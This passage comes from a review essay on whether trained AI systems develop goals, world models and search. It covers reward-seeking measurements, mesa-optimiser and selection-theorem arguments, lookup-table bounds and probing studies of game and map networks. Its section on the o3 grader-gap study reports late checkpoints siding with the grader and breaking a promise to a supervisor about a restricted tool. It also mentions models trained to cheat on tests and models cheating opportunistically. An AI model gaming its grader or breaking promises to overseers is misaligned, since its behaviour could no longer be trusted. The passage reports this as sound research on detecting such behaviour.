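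Goals can also take many bits to describe. If training covered 1,000 kinds of task, and the standard for success in each took 500 bits to describe, storing every standard would take 500,000 bits. But a system that can already work out what a grader is looking for needs only a short instruction to work that out and do it. A goal that refers to something the system already models takes few bits to store, and it covers tasks that nobody listed. This is one reason to expect training on many tasks to produce systems that aim at the score itself.

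### Measuring whom a model tries to please

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested several versions of OpenAI's language model o3 for reward-seeking. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a well-behaved model do the same things. To distinguish them, the researchers had to make the model believe that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers wanted.

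They did this by training two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. In one version, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of writing repetition in the Python language) while users prefer ordinary for-loops. The other version swaps the preferences. Both copies then write code. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, they define the *grader gap* as

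rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them − rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards loops.

If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. Teaching one copy a single belief wouldn't be enough, because reading about comprehensions may bring them to mind or suggest that users like them too. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, since models often recognise that as a test. In one of their examples, a model sides with users because it thinks graders will reward this.

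The grader gap measures one kind of goal-directedness, so if it works, it should detect the goal in models whose goal the experimenters already know. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model's gaps favoured the party it had been trained to please. They also measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on tests for reward. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, which was consistent with Redwood's view that cheating was less deeply ingrained in that model.

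The o3 versions were checkpoints saved at successive points in a single reinforcement-learning run, which trained for capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests and three matters of style, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed little, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

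The largest effect was in a test of honesty in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

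The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so telling it that the grader rewards finishing made little difference. Nearly all of the effect came from telling it the opposite. This is consistent with the model having already assumed that the grader mainly rewards results. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because they all discuss honesty.

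This is better evidence of a goal than good performance alone. The late checkpoint passes a test like the one with the rat and the moved water, because a new belief about the grader redirects its behaviour in tasks that the documents never covered. The study doesn't show where in the network such a goal would be, or whether it is a single thing. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations, and expect that a model may seek the grader's approval in coding tasks but not in ordinary chat. Their measure also doesn't distinguish seeking approval for its own sake from seeking it as a means to something else.

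The trend over training comes from one run of one model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the trend with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. This was a course project on a different model, so it isn't strong evidence against the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models seek reward.

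### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Two simpler models help explain this prediction.

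*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a biological formula for how traits spread through a population. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance between the trait and reward, divided by the average reward. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 50%. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016, and the average reward is 0.52. If training reproduces attempts in proportion to their success, the trait's frequency rises by 0.016/0.52, or about 3 percentage points, to 23%.

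A trait doesn't have to cause success to spread through training. The paper's first experiment trained a small table of actions in which reward depended only on a hidden quality, and the trait was only correlated with that quality, to varying degrees. Traits with a positive correlation spread and those with a negative one declined, almost exactly as the equation predicted. A trait that none of the available actions displayed couldn't change at all. Since the policy was just a table, a trait can evidently spread through training without any goal behind it.

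*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, adds learning and variety. It divides a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on *local skills*, which suit a particular environment. If p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, and r and l are the success rates of the two kinds, then the core of the model is roughly

p′ = p(1 − p)(r − l),

where p′ is the rate at which p changes. The share grows as long as reward-seeking works better. If it starts at one attempt in 1,000 and succeeds 10 percentage points more often, it takes 69 units of time to reach half of all attempts. Starting at one in a million, it takes 138.

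But local skills improve with practice, and at first they get nearly all of the practice. If they would catch up with reward-seeking after 50 units of practice, then in a single environment reward-seeking loses its advantage before it becomes dominant, and levels off at about 13% of attempts.

If the same computation is spread over 100 environments, each gets a hundredth of the practice, but what the model learns in one carries over partly to the others. Suppose 10% of a change in reward-seeking carries over to each of the other 99 environments, but only 1% of an improvement in local skill does. Reward-seeking then develops at (1 + 99 × 0.10)/100, or about 11%, of its former speed, while local skills improve at (1 + 99 × 0.01)/100, or about 2%, of theirs.

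| | 1 environment | 100 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Local skills catch up after | 50 units | about 2,500 units |
| Reward-seeking would reach half of attempts after | 69 units | about 630 units |
| Which is first | local skills | reward-seeking |

With a budget of 1,000 units, local skills win in one environment and reward-seeking wins in 100. Variety slows both strategies, but it slows reward-seeking much less because reward-seeking carries over between environments. These numbers are only illustrative. *Physics of RL* runs training until nothing changes instead of fixing the budget. In its simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to win, and the relationship was close to a straight line on log-log axes.

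The conclusion depends on two assumptions: that reasoning about reward helps on average, and that it carries over at least as well as local skills do. *Physics of RL* itself warns against taking the details too seriously, and suggests building small models in which researchers could measure these quantities. One commenter pointed out that the model ignores the extra work that reasoning about reward can take. If a system needs the local skill anyway and thinking about the grader only adds to the work, training should favour the local skill alone. The local skill is then another example of a simple heuristic, and such heuristics limit the compression argument in the same way.

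Even if training favoured a general strategy, we would not know which goal it had favoured. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should find several related motivations at least comparably plausible, and that these carry different risks. Training might also favour something that isn't a goal. Arithmetic, as the same commenter noted, also carries over from one environment to the next, so varied training should favour it for much the same reason.

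## From agent-like behaviour to agent-like structure, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues argued that varied training also favours search. They predicted that training would sometimes produce a *learned optimiser*, or mesa-optimiser, which is a trained system that itself searches for actions that score well on an internal objective. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, have since tried to turn such predictions into theorems, but so far they have proved much more about lookup tables than about agents.

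### Searching in advance or on the spot

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Narrowing all possible policies down to good ones takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these bits by tuning the system in advance, or the system can supply some of them by searching while it runs.

They use a toy model to compare the two. Suppose training has P bits to spend, and the system will face N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Producing a system that can supply x bits by its own search costs f(x) bits of training. Training must divide whatever is left among all N situations, but the system can direct its whole search at the situation it is in. Each situation therefore gets

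(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the x that makes this largest. They leave f open. If f(x) = x² and P = 10,000, the results are:

| Situations | Bits from search | Bits from tuning | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9,999.75 | 10,000.25 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
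| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With one situation, search adds almost nothing. With 200 or more, it is worth spending the entire training budget on it.

Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model's assumptions are questionable. The most important here is that no two situations have anything in common, which excludes heuristics from the start. A heuristic such as the left-wall rule works in every maze without loops, so one policy can solve a thousand such mazes, and search adds little.

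Their other argument is about description length. A program that searches is a compressed version of the policy it carries out, because it stores a method for finding good actions instead of the actions themselves. Suppose a system sees a single long maze and has to output a route through it. A stored route gets longer with the maze, but a general path-finding program doesn't. In the 100-cell example, the map and planner together took 2,400 bits. A system that can see the maze needs no stored map, only the planner, which takes 2,000 bits. At 2 bits a move, a stored route of more than 1,000 moves would take more space than that. Pressure for short programs could therefore produce a system that solves all mazes, even if training contained only one. Search would have no such benefit if the right answers were random noise, because noise can't be compressed.

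A penalty on running time should instead favour heuristics over search, because training can do the work beforehand. Hubinger and colleagues offer a "speculative conjecture" that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can be a learned optimiser. A program can reuse the same few lines to examine each candidate, but a circuit has no loops, so each step of a search needs its own gates. Limiting the circuit's size therefore also limits how much it can compute. In this respect, one pass through a transformer is closer to a circuit than to a looping program. A system that can save intermediate results and return to them, such as a model that writes out its reasoning, is less restricted.

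Training also has to be able to find the optimiser. Methods such as gradient descent work through many small improvements, so they may fail to build a search algorithm, because part of one may perform no better than none. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem *reachability*. They think a process that searches for the shortest program might well find an optimiser, but they are less sure about realistic training.

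Chess has since provided a partial test. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that playing it well arguably required search during the game, and that a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like it. Strong networks now choose their moves in a single pass, which leaves no room for a long search, so training must have done much more of the computation in advance than Hubinger and colleagues expected.

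### The agent that wrote the table

Also in 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Garrabrant doubted that anyone could define these terms in a way that made the claim both true and interesting, but thought that trying would clarify what they should mean.

A giant lookup table is an apparent counterexample, since it can behave like an agent without containing any of an agent's parts. Garrabrant answered that producing the table may require an agent. There are 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible 200-bit tables for the 100-cell maze, and only a tiny fraction of them lead to the target from every cell. Anyone who has a good one almost certainly got it from a process that could distinguish good moves from bad. A short program that prints every possible table doesn't avoid this problem, because picking out a good one requires the same knowledge. The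 full conjecture is that the agent must be in the program, in the program's causal history, or in the process that brought the program to someone's attention.

McDermott's table compiled from Aunt Bertha fits this version well, since a model of her mind had to run before the table could exist. The appeal to history can also be stretched to cover the digger wasp *Sphex*, which responds to the same stimulus with the same routine each time and doesn't seem to plan. One could say that evolution did the searching, with generations of ancestral wasps as its model of the world. But if every process that gathers information about outcomes counts as a search, the conjecture becomes true almost by definition.

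The historical version is also of little use for studying trained networks. Gradient descent is a search guided by an explicit objective, so every trained network has an optimiser in its history. People who worry about learned optimisers want to know whether the network contains another one.

### Selection theorems

*Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposed a research programme to find selection theorems, which are results about the kinds of agent that natural selection, training or economic competition will favour in a broad class of environments. Wentworth wants these theorems to identify an agent's parts, how those parts exchange information, and how they relate to the underlying neurons or code.

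The coherence theorems are an example, but they leave large gaps. They identify a utility function and a set of probabilities as the agent's parts, and the agent interacts with its surroundings only through bets. They show only that the agent behaves as if it had these parts, not how neurons or code would implement them. Wentworth tried to fill a gap of this sort with his work on the good regulator theorem, which put a posterior into the regulator's memory.

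In a review published with Wentworth's proposal, DragonGod compares selection theorems to a classic result about sorting. Ten items can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and comparing two items isn't guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities. So no method that works by comparing pairs, including any not yet invented, can always sort ten items in fewer than 22 comparisons. DragonGod hopes for equally general guarantees about AI systems, but doubts that "agent" is the right category for them. A language model trained only to predict text is powerful but isn't obviously an agent.

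The comparison also shows why the programme is difficult. The sorting theorem sets a minimum amount of work for every method but does not determine how a method organises that work. Merge sort and heap sort, for example, both come close to the minimum but are organised very differently.

Some selection theorems now exist. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that agents with low average regret on certain families of prediction tasks must keep the information about their past that those tasks require. Nayebi also stresses that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between situations that its tasks never test. These results are about prediction and memory, which an agent could have without searching or having a goal of its own.

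### Steering distant parts of the world

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) described the theorem that was the programme's ultimate goal. It would show that a system very probably has an internal world model and a search process if it robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of their possible states. Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a precise statement and proof, a prize that would shrink to zero over about a year.

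Wentworth's rules exclude most of the older results. A proof that a system behaves as if it had a model and a search doesn't count, because the theorem has to be about internal structure. The environment must also be rich enough to resemble everyday life, including facts that the system can't observe. A disproof has to meet a higher standard than a proof, because it must rule out every realistic mathematical setting, while a proof needs only one. For example, showing that the claim fails for arbitrary programs in arbitrary environments isn't enough, because real agents and environments aren't arbitrary.

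Wentworth uses "search" to mean a separate part of the system that takes in a goal, from a fairly wide range of goals, and returns a plan for achieving it. Apart from random noise, only these goals and plans pass between it and the rest of the system. This is broader than what Wentworth calls "brute-force search", which is listing possible actions and evaluating their consequences. Someone who plans a holiday by dealing with the flights, then the hotel, then the visa is searching in the broader sense, without listing every possible trip.

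Taken literally, this description also fits a table of routes for 100 targets, because it takes in a target and returns a route. The description excludes tables only if size is also limited or there are too many goals to list. Wentworth does expect a proof to rely on compression. An agreed definition of search would also help, but *Searching for Search* says "we don't even know what 'search' is".

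Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Wentworth's post, gives a reason to expect a general-purpose search. To keep something distant in a chosen state, a system has to predict what would disturb that state and counteract it in advance. If new kinds of disturbance keep arriving, a system with limited memory can't store a response to each. It needs a method that can work out a response from its model of the world, whatever the goal.

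One such method is to solve an easier version of the problem first. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives a quick estimate of the distance to any target, so a planner can explore the most promising cells first. The same method helps in planning delivery routes. A system can store the method once and apply it to every goal and sub-goal, so a limit on the system's size should favour this approach.

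Ruthenis adds that this reasoning applies only when the disturbances are powerful and varied. An ordinary thermostat needs only a simple rule, but one that had to keep a room warm while a hostile civilisation tried to cool it would need much more.

### Flint's objections

Alex Flint replied to Wentworth that even a system that plans well might have no separate world model. Flint imagines an agent that starts with a rough plan and improves it in rounds. In each round, the agent samples some possible descriptions of the world, scores each by how well it fits the evidence, and adjusts the plan slightly to suit them all, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

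Suppose the agent has to set a heating unit to cancel an unknown disturbance, and its loss is the square of the disturbance that remains. Given the evidence, the disturbance is either 2 or 6, and 2 is three times as likely. Each round moves the setting a little towards −2 or −6, with three times as much weight on −2, and over many rounds it settles near −3. An agent that first worked out the probabilities and then planned would also choose −3, because the average disturbance is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. But Flint's agent never stores its overall beliefs about the disturbance. Flint thinks that someone with only its machine code might find it very hard to tell which part was the model and which was the planning.

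This is a good objection to a theorem that agents must have separate parts for modelling and planning. It does less damage to the idea that the agent has a world model in some sense, since the agent still has to generate possible worlds and compare them with the evidence. Flint also concedes that the tangled version generally needs more computation, and would be very interested in a proof that the most efficient version must separate modelling from planning. Such a proof would derive an agent's structure from a limit on computing time.

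Flint also lists things that steer distant parts of the world without planning. A virus can make a whole population cough, and a computer can run a script that exploits a security flaw to take over machines around the world. Adam Jermyn answered that neither is robust, because people acquire immunity or invent vaccines, and programmers patch the flaw. Eigil Rischel argued that a computer is very unlikely to contain such a script unless a person put it there, which returns to Garrabrant's appeal to history. Flint replied that atoms are even less likely to form a person by chance than to form the script.

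In another of Flint's examples, which resembles evolution, a computer sends out simple robots every day to collect some resource, and the next day it builds more of the kinds that collected the most. The robots don't plan, and the computer only compares results. The system gets better at collecting over time, yet it is hard to say where its world model or planning would be.

It would improve much faster if the computer used data from the robots to train a predictor of how a given robot would perform, then searched for good designs before building any. This version clearly has a world model and a search. Engineers added both to save time, as the compression and efficiency arguments would suggest, but they already knew this way of building things. Flint suspects this is only one of several ways to organise information for action.

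### A theorem with blanks in it

Altair's 2024 post *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* tries to specify what a theorem would be about. At each step, the environment sends the policy an observation, and the policy updates its memory and sends back an action, which changes the environment's state. Each policy in some large class runs for T steps in every environment in another class, and receives a score for its overall performance.

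The next step is to discard every policy that performs badly or is too long. Let L be the cap on description length in bits, and let ε be the largest permitted shortfall from ideal performance. The hoped-for theorem is that every remaining policy π satisfies

A(π) ≥ f(L, ε, T),

where A(π) is its degree of agent structure. A lookup table might have a degree of 0 and an ideal agent a degree of 1. Someone who knew a network's size, how long it had run and how well it had performed could then calculate the minimum amount of agent structure inside it.

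Ideally, this minimum would approach 1 as T grows, ε shrinks and L falls towards the length of a real agent's program. Longer runs should give agents time to outperform heuristics, and they soon require tables too long for the cap. With two possible observations per step, a table that covers 30 steps has about 2.1 billion rows.

Altair says that this is "not a conjecture" yet, because most of the objects in it are undefined. He leaves open which environments to include, how to measure performance, and how to describe policies so that they have structure as well as behaviour. The largest gap is the definition of A. Altair adds that a whole family of policies might perform perfectly with no agent structure, in which case no useful f exists.

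Defining A by the number of bits of instructions needed to turn a program that is clearly an agent into π would make a giant table count as almost an agent. A very short instruction is enough to produce the table from the agent: "run this agent on every possible history and store its answers."

Choosing the environments is difficult too. In the 100-cell maze, the 2,000-bit program with numbered cells performs perfectly without searching, so any cap that allows the 2,400-bit map and planner also allows this program. Altair wants a more diverse class of environments because of problems like this. If the walls changed from run to run, the stored numbering would be useless, though nobody has shown that diversity rules out every such program.

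The post mentions that tables can also be excluded by requiring good performance in environments outside the original class, because a finite table will eventually have no row for a new situation. Later work has developed both approaches, one using length and the other an endless supply of new tasks.

### The smallest possible table

Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, calculates how short a lookup table can be made by compression. Suppose a black box has answered k different inputs correctly. A table that does this has 2k cells, k for the inputs and k for the outputs. Each cell can hold a short codeword instead of the full string, with a separate program to translate between the two.

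If string i appears in nᵢ cells and its codeword has lᵢ bits, the table takes Σ nᵢlᵢ bits. The codewords can't all be short, because the program must be able to tell where one ends and the next begins. This requires

Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1,

a condition known as the Kraft–McMillan inequality. A one-bit codeword uses up half of the available total, and a three-bit codeword uses an eighth. Subject to this condition, the total length is smallest when lᵢ = log₂(2k/nᵢ), so strings that appear often get short codewords, as common letters do in Morse code.

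Four inputs and four outputs, all different, need eight codewords of 3 bits each, or 24 bits in total. If all four inputs have the same output, that output needs a codeword of only 1 bit. The inputs still take 12 bits, but the outputs take 4, for a total of 16. Questions with many different answers are therefore better for exposing a table.

If all the entries are different, the smallest table takes

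2k log₂(2k)

bits. For k = 31,400 this is slightly more than a million, so a program of a million bits that has answered 31,400 such questions correctly can't be a lookup table. A real table would need even more space, since the formula leaves out the programs that encode, decode and search the entries.

The bound is much less useful for large networks, because size alone rules out little. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each take up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is enough for about 2 × 10¹¹ pairs. Asking that many questions at one per second would take more than 6,000 years.

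Random questions help much more, as in Shieber's argument. There are 10²⁰ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a table with 2 × 10¹¹ of their products would cover about one pair in 500 million. A system that multiplied even a few randomly chosen pairs correctly would almost certainly be doing something other than looking up whole products.

The bound also depends on defining a table as one in which each row stores both the input and the output. The 200-bit table for the 100-cell maze stores only the moves, because the cell number determines where to look. If the four moves are equally common, Harwood's formula gives a minimum of about 1,060 bits for the same 100 answers, more than five times the table's actual length. One commenter raised the related case of a program that scrambles each input into a row number, then looks up that row. Harwood agreed that ruling out tables anywhere in a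 program requires relying on the number of different outputs. An agent that chooses among four moves has only four, so the length of its program is weak evidence of whether it uses a table.

Another commenter objected that tables and computations are two ends of a spectrum. A program might reduce its input to a remainder and then look up the answer. Or it might contain only a test for correct answers, and try every possibility until one passes. Harwood accepts that hybrids exist, but sees a structural difference between them and a pure table. In a table, even a compressed one, each input has an identifiable entry.

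One example is the function that squares the last digit of a whole number. A program can find the last digit and look up its square in a table of ten rows, so 94 and 1,234 share a row. Harwood counts this as computing the function because the program captures a real regularity and works for numbers that nobody has tested, while a finite table that lists whole numbers one by one eventually runs out.

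A third participant replied that almost all real programs mix tables with computation, and that predicting a black box usually requires knowing which algorithm it runs. Harwood agreed with this too. The bound can rule out one kind of mechanism, but choosing among the others requires different evidence.

### Policies that keep working as the world grows

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, the product of a Dovetail fellowship, adds new tasks without end. It models each policy as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads a string one symbol at a time and changes state as it goes. The string encodes the goal and everything that has happened so far, and the machine's final state determines the agent's next action.

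A lookup-table policy in this setting lists actions for a finite number of inputs and takes the same default action for all others. The environments form an infinite sequence, each with finitely many starting positions and goals. A policy's performance is the sum of its chances of success over all combinations of start and goal. One policy is more *robust* than another if its performance grows faster along the sequence.

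For example, suppose there is a corridor of every length, and the agent has to reach a target cell and stay there. A corridor of n cells has n² combinations of start and target. An agent that always moves right ends up in the last cell, so it succeeds only when that cell is the target, in n of the n² cases. An agent with a lookup table could store the correct moves for every case in corridors of up to ten cells and move right in all others.

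| Policy | Successes with 10 cells | Successes with 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Always move right | 10 of 100 | 1,000 of 1,000,000 |
| Table up to 10 cells, otherwise move right | 100 of 100 | 1,000 of 1,000,000 |
| Move towards the target | 100 of 100 | 1,000,000 of 1,000,000 |

The first half of the proof generalises the second row. A finite table covers only finitely many combinations of start and goal. In all the others, the agent always takes its default action, so its total can exceed the default policy's by at most a fixed amount. A policy whose lead over every default policy grows without bound therefore cannot be a finite lookup table.

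The second half derives a fact about structure. If only one action were the answer to infinitely many inputs, the inputs with other answers would fit into a finite list, and the policy would be a table. So a policy that isn't a table has at least two actions that are each the answer to infinitely many inputs. For each of these actions, some of the inputs must be longer than the machine's number of states. While reading such an input, the machine must enter some state twice, so it goes round a loop on the way to the action.

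These two cycles can be the same loop of states, although the post describes them as distinct. For example, a two-state machine that switches state at every symbol has only one loop, but it takes one action after an even number of symbols and another after an odd number. The important difference from a table is that the policy has at least two actions that it takes after infinitely many histories, while a table has only its default action.

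The corridor shows how little structure this requires. A machine can read the current cell and the target as binary numbers of equal length, taking one digit from each at a time, from the left. For cell 5 (0101) and target 12 (1100), the first pair is 0 and 1, so the target is further right. If the machine ignores the rest of the history, it can handle every corridor with three states: "equal so far", "target to the right" and "target to the left". It meets the theorem's conditions, but it only follows the heuristic "move towards the target", without search or a model of what its moves do. It also depends on an encoding that lines up the digits. The theorem allows any encoding that gives different inputs different strings, so the encoding can do some of the computation before the machine starts to read.

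The post says that its loops are "a long way" from what an agent would need. A similar result holds for pushdown automata, which are finite automata with a stack for memory, and the post suggests extending it to ordinary computer programs. It also raises the possibility that stronger assumptions about the environment could force something like a world model or a search. The approach is also limited in practice, because any real system will meet only finitely many inputs in its lifetime, and some finite table would cover them all. Excluding that table again requires a limit on size or on training.

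### Heuristics, hybrids and agents

A system that isn't a table may still be a heuristic, a mixture of rules and small tables, or an agent. *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, published in March 2026, argues that language models are mixtures, made up of a huge number of small programs, or circuits, each only a limited number of steps deep. A network can hold more circuits than it has neurons because the circuits share neurons. Another shallow process picks which circuits to use, and a circuit can use the results of other circuits.

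According to the post, its author would have predicted in 2019 that systems as capable as those of early 2026 would be "almost uncontrollable optimizers". Instead, the models had no apparent agent structure. When stuck, they tended to try one strategy after another and made little use of the details of earlier failures. When they cheated, they seemed to do so opportunistically, without hiding it afterwards or making it part of a larger plan.

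These are impressions of behaviour, and an agent that planned badly might give the same impressions. They also fit poorly with Højmark and colleagues' experiments on o3, in which a new belief about the grader changed the model's choices across many tasks. A collection of separate circuits could produce that pattern only if many of them used the same information about the grader.

Commenters on the post questioned whether a system built from shallow parts must itself be shallow. One pointed out that people can build any program from logic gates, which are also shallow. Others disputed the claim that a model can pass only about ten bits, a single token's worth, from one step to the next, because a transformer processing a new token can also read the internal states it computed for earlier ones. The post concedes that long chains of thought allow much more sequential computation, and that its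 author hasn't worked out how this affects the argument.

Levesque's Book B relies on a table of 100 sums, but anyone who follows its instructions is still adding. Similarly, a planner could consist entirely of small lookups, as long as they were ordered so that together they generated possible actions and compared the results. So someone who finds only shallow circuits in a network still has to work out what those circuits compute together.

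## What has been found inside trained networks, 2022 to 2026

To find out what a trained network computes, researchers often train a *probe*, a small program that reads some fact about the world from the network's internal activations. To check whether the network uses this information, they change the activations and see how the output changes. Most of the networks in these studies were trained to predict the next item in a sequence or to win a game, and were not explicitly trained to build a world model or to search.

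### Boards and puzzles

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and flip each other's. The network never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves. The researchers decoded the board from the network's activations using probes, which are small classifiers trained for this purpose. When they edited this internal board, the predicted moves changed to match. Their probes were nonlinear, so, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns, a probe might have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues largely settled this in 2023 by showing that a linear probe is enough if it distinguishes the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, instead of black from white.

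A transformer trained to predict the next Othello move keeps track of the board, though much of the board has no bearing on that move. Later positions in a transformer read from earlier ones, so training on later moves also adjusts what the network computes at earlier positions. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, developed a way to measure how much each part of the training signal contributes to such a feature, and used it to trace the origins of the network's board representation.

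Researchers who studied the network's individual neurons in 2024 found a large collection of local rules, such as one that treats a particular square as empty if no earlier move names it. The network seems to work out the board with these rules rather than with a compact procedure like the few lines of code a programmer would write. It still has a model, because the rules together produce a board that it uses.

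Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a network on written-out solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles, and it completed 97.5% of new ones. Unexpectedly, linear probes could identify the digit in a given cell only 80% of the time, but they were always right about whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box, which is what the rules depend on. When Kniazev and Fijalkow altered the activations to indicate that the digit the network was about to write was already in the cell's row, column and box, the network's first choice changed in 99% of cases.

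This information is easy to get, though, because a program can check whether a row contains a 7 by looking for nine possible clues in its input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg wanted their definition of a world model to exclude such cases, so the Sudoku result is better evidence of how a network organises information than of whether it has a model. The result also doesn't show that the network invented a search, because the solutions it learned from came from a conventional solver and included that solver's wrong guesses and corrections.

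*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) lists similar findings for chess, and for space and time in large language models. It adds that these tasks are too complex for researchers to tell which statistical patterns in the data produce the internal structure. Those patterns are easier to identify with artificial data.

### Ten dimensions instead of 242

In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from processes with a few hidden states. A linear map from the activations recovered the belief state after each sequence. The recovered belief states formed the fractal pattern that theory predicts.

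Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, asked how a network stores beliefs about several things at once. They ran five hidden processes in parallel and encoded each combination of their five outputs as a single token. A belief about one process takes two numbers, so tracking the five separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. After training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations.

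Tight memory would favour this compact form, but memory wasn't tight here. Networks with 480 dimensions, twice what the full version needs, gave similar results. When the researchers made the processes depend on each other, so that separate beliefs lost some accuracy, the networks still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions later. Training apparently favours the compact form even when the network has room for the full one.

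In these processes, each belief gives a different set of probabilities for the next output, so an observer could work out the beliefs from the network's predictions alone. The experiments show how networks arrange the information needed for the next prediction, but they are weaker evidence that networks keep any information beyond that.

### A street map and a compass

A network can also predict very well and still seem to lack a coherent model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan to predict each turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. The most accurate network, trained on random walks through the streets, made legal turns 99% of the time. The researchers nevertheless concluded that it was far from having recovered the real map, because the map they reconstructed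 from its turns bore little resemblance to Manhattan and its routes broke down when they forced it to take detours.

Two years later Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside this network and found an accurate map. They could decode the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the network used this information, they edited its activations to encode a different intersection, one turn from the taxi's destination. In 200 sampled cases, the network chose the turn that led from there to the destination 93% of the time. When they inserted a random intersection instead, it chose that turn 8% of the time.

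The map includes the effects of actions, which the Othello experiments didn't test. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the code for an intersection and gave the network a turn, the code that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection for 77% of streets. This is close to the transition function in Richens and colleagues' definition, but it is inside the network, whereas theirs only has to be recoverable from behaviour.

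The errors occur because the network's codes for different intersections overlap. It stores 4,516 intersections in a space where 244 dimensions carry 90% of the variation. Rides in training began 9 moves from the destination, while in the reconstruction test the shortest route was typically 32 moves. The network's signal for its current position weakens when it is far from its destination and many moves into a ride. The code for another intersection can then override the correct one, and the network makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Many of these turns are also legal at the network's actual position, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar codes. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

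The network chooses among legal turns using what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, which encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. Without the compass, the turns remained legal but the taxi had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. So the network combines a map with the "move towards the target" heuristic from the maze of 100 cells. Beckmann and colleagues report no search through possible routes, and the destination is part of the input.

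They ran the same tests on networks that had learned from efficient routes:

| Training data | Intersections decoded reliably | Next intersections decoded | Compass error | Reached the destination despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with noise | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 63.1% |

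The original criticism therefore still applies to the networks in the first two rows. They have a usable sense of direction but hardly any map, presumably because a taxi on an efficient route needs only a rough sense of direction. Random walks go everywhere, so predicting them requires knowing where the taxi is. The networks also differed in size, but a much narrower one trained on random walks had an equally good map, so the training data is the likelier cause of the difference. Similarly, in Wentworth's good regulator theorem, the variety of tasks determined how much the regulator had to remember.

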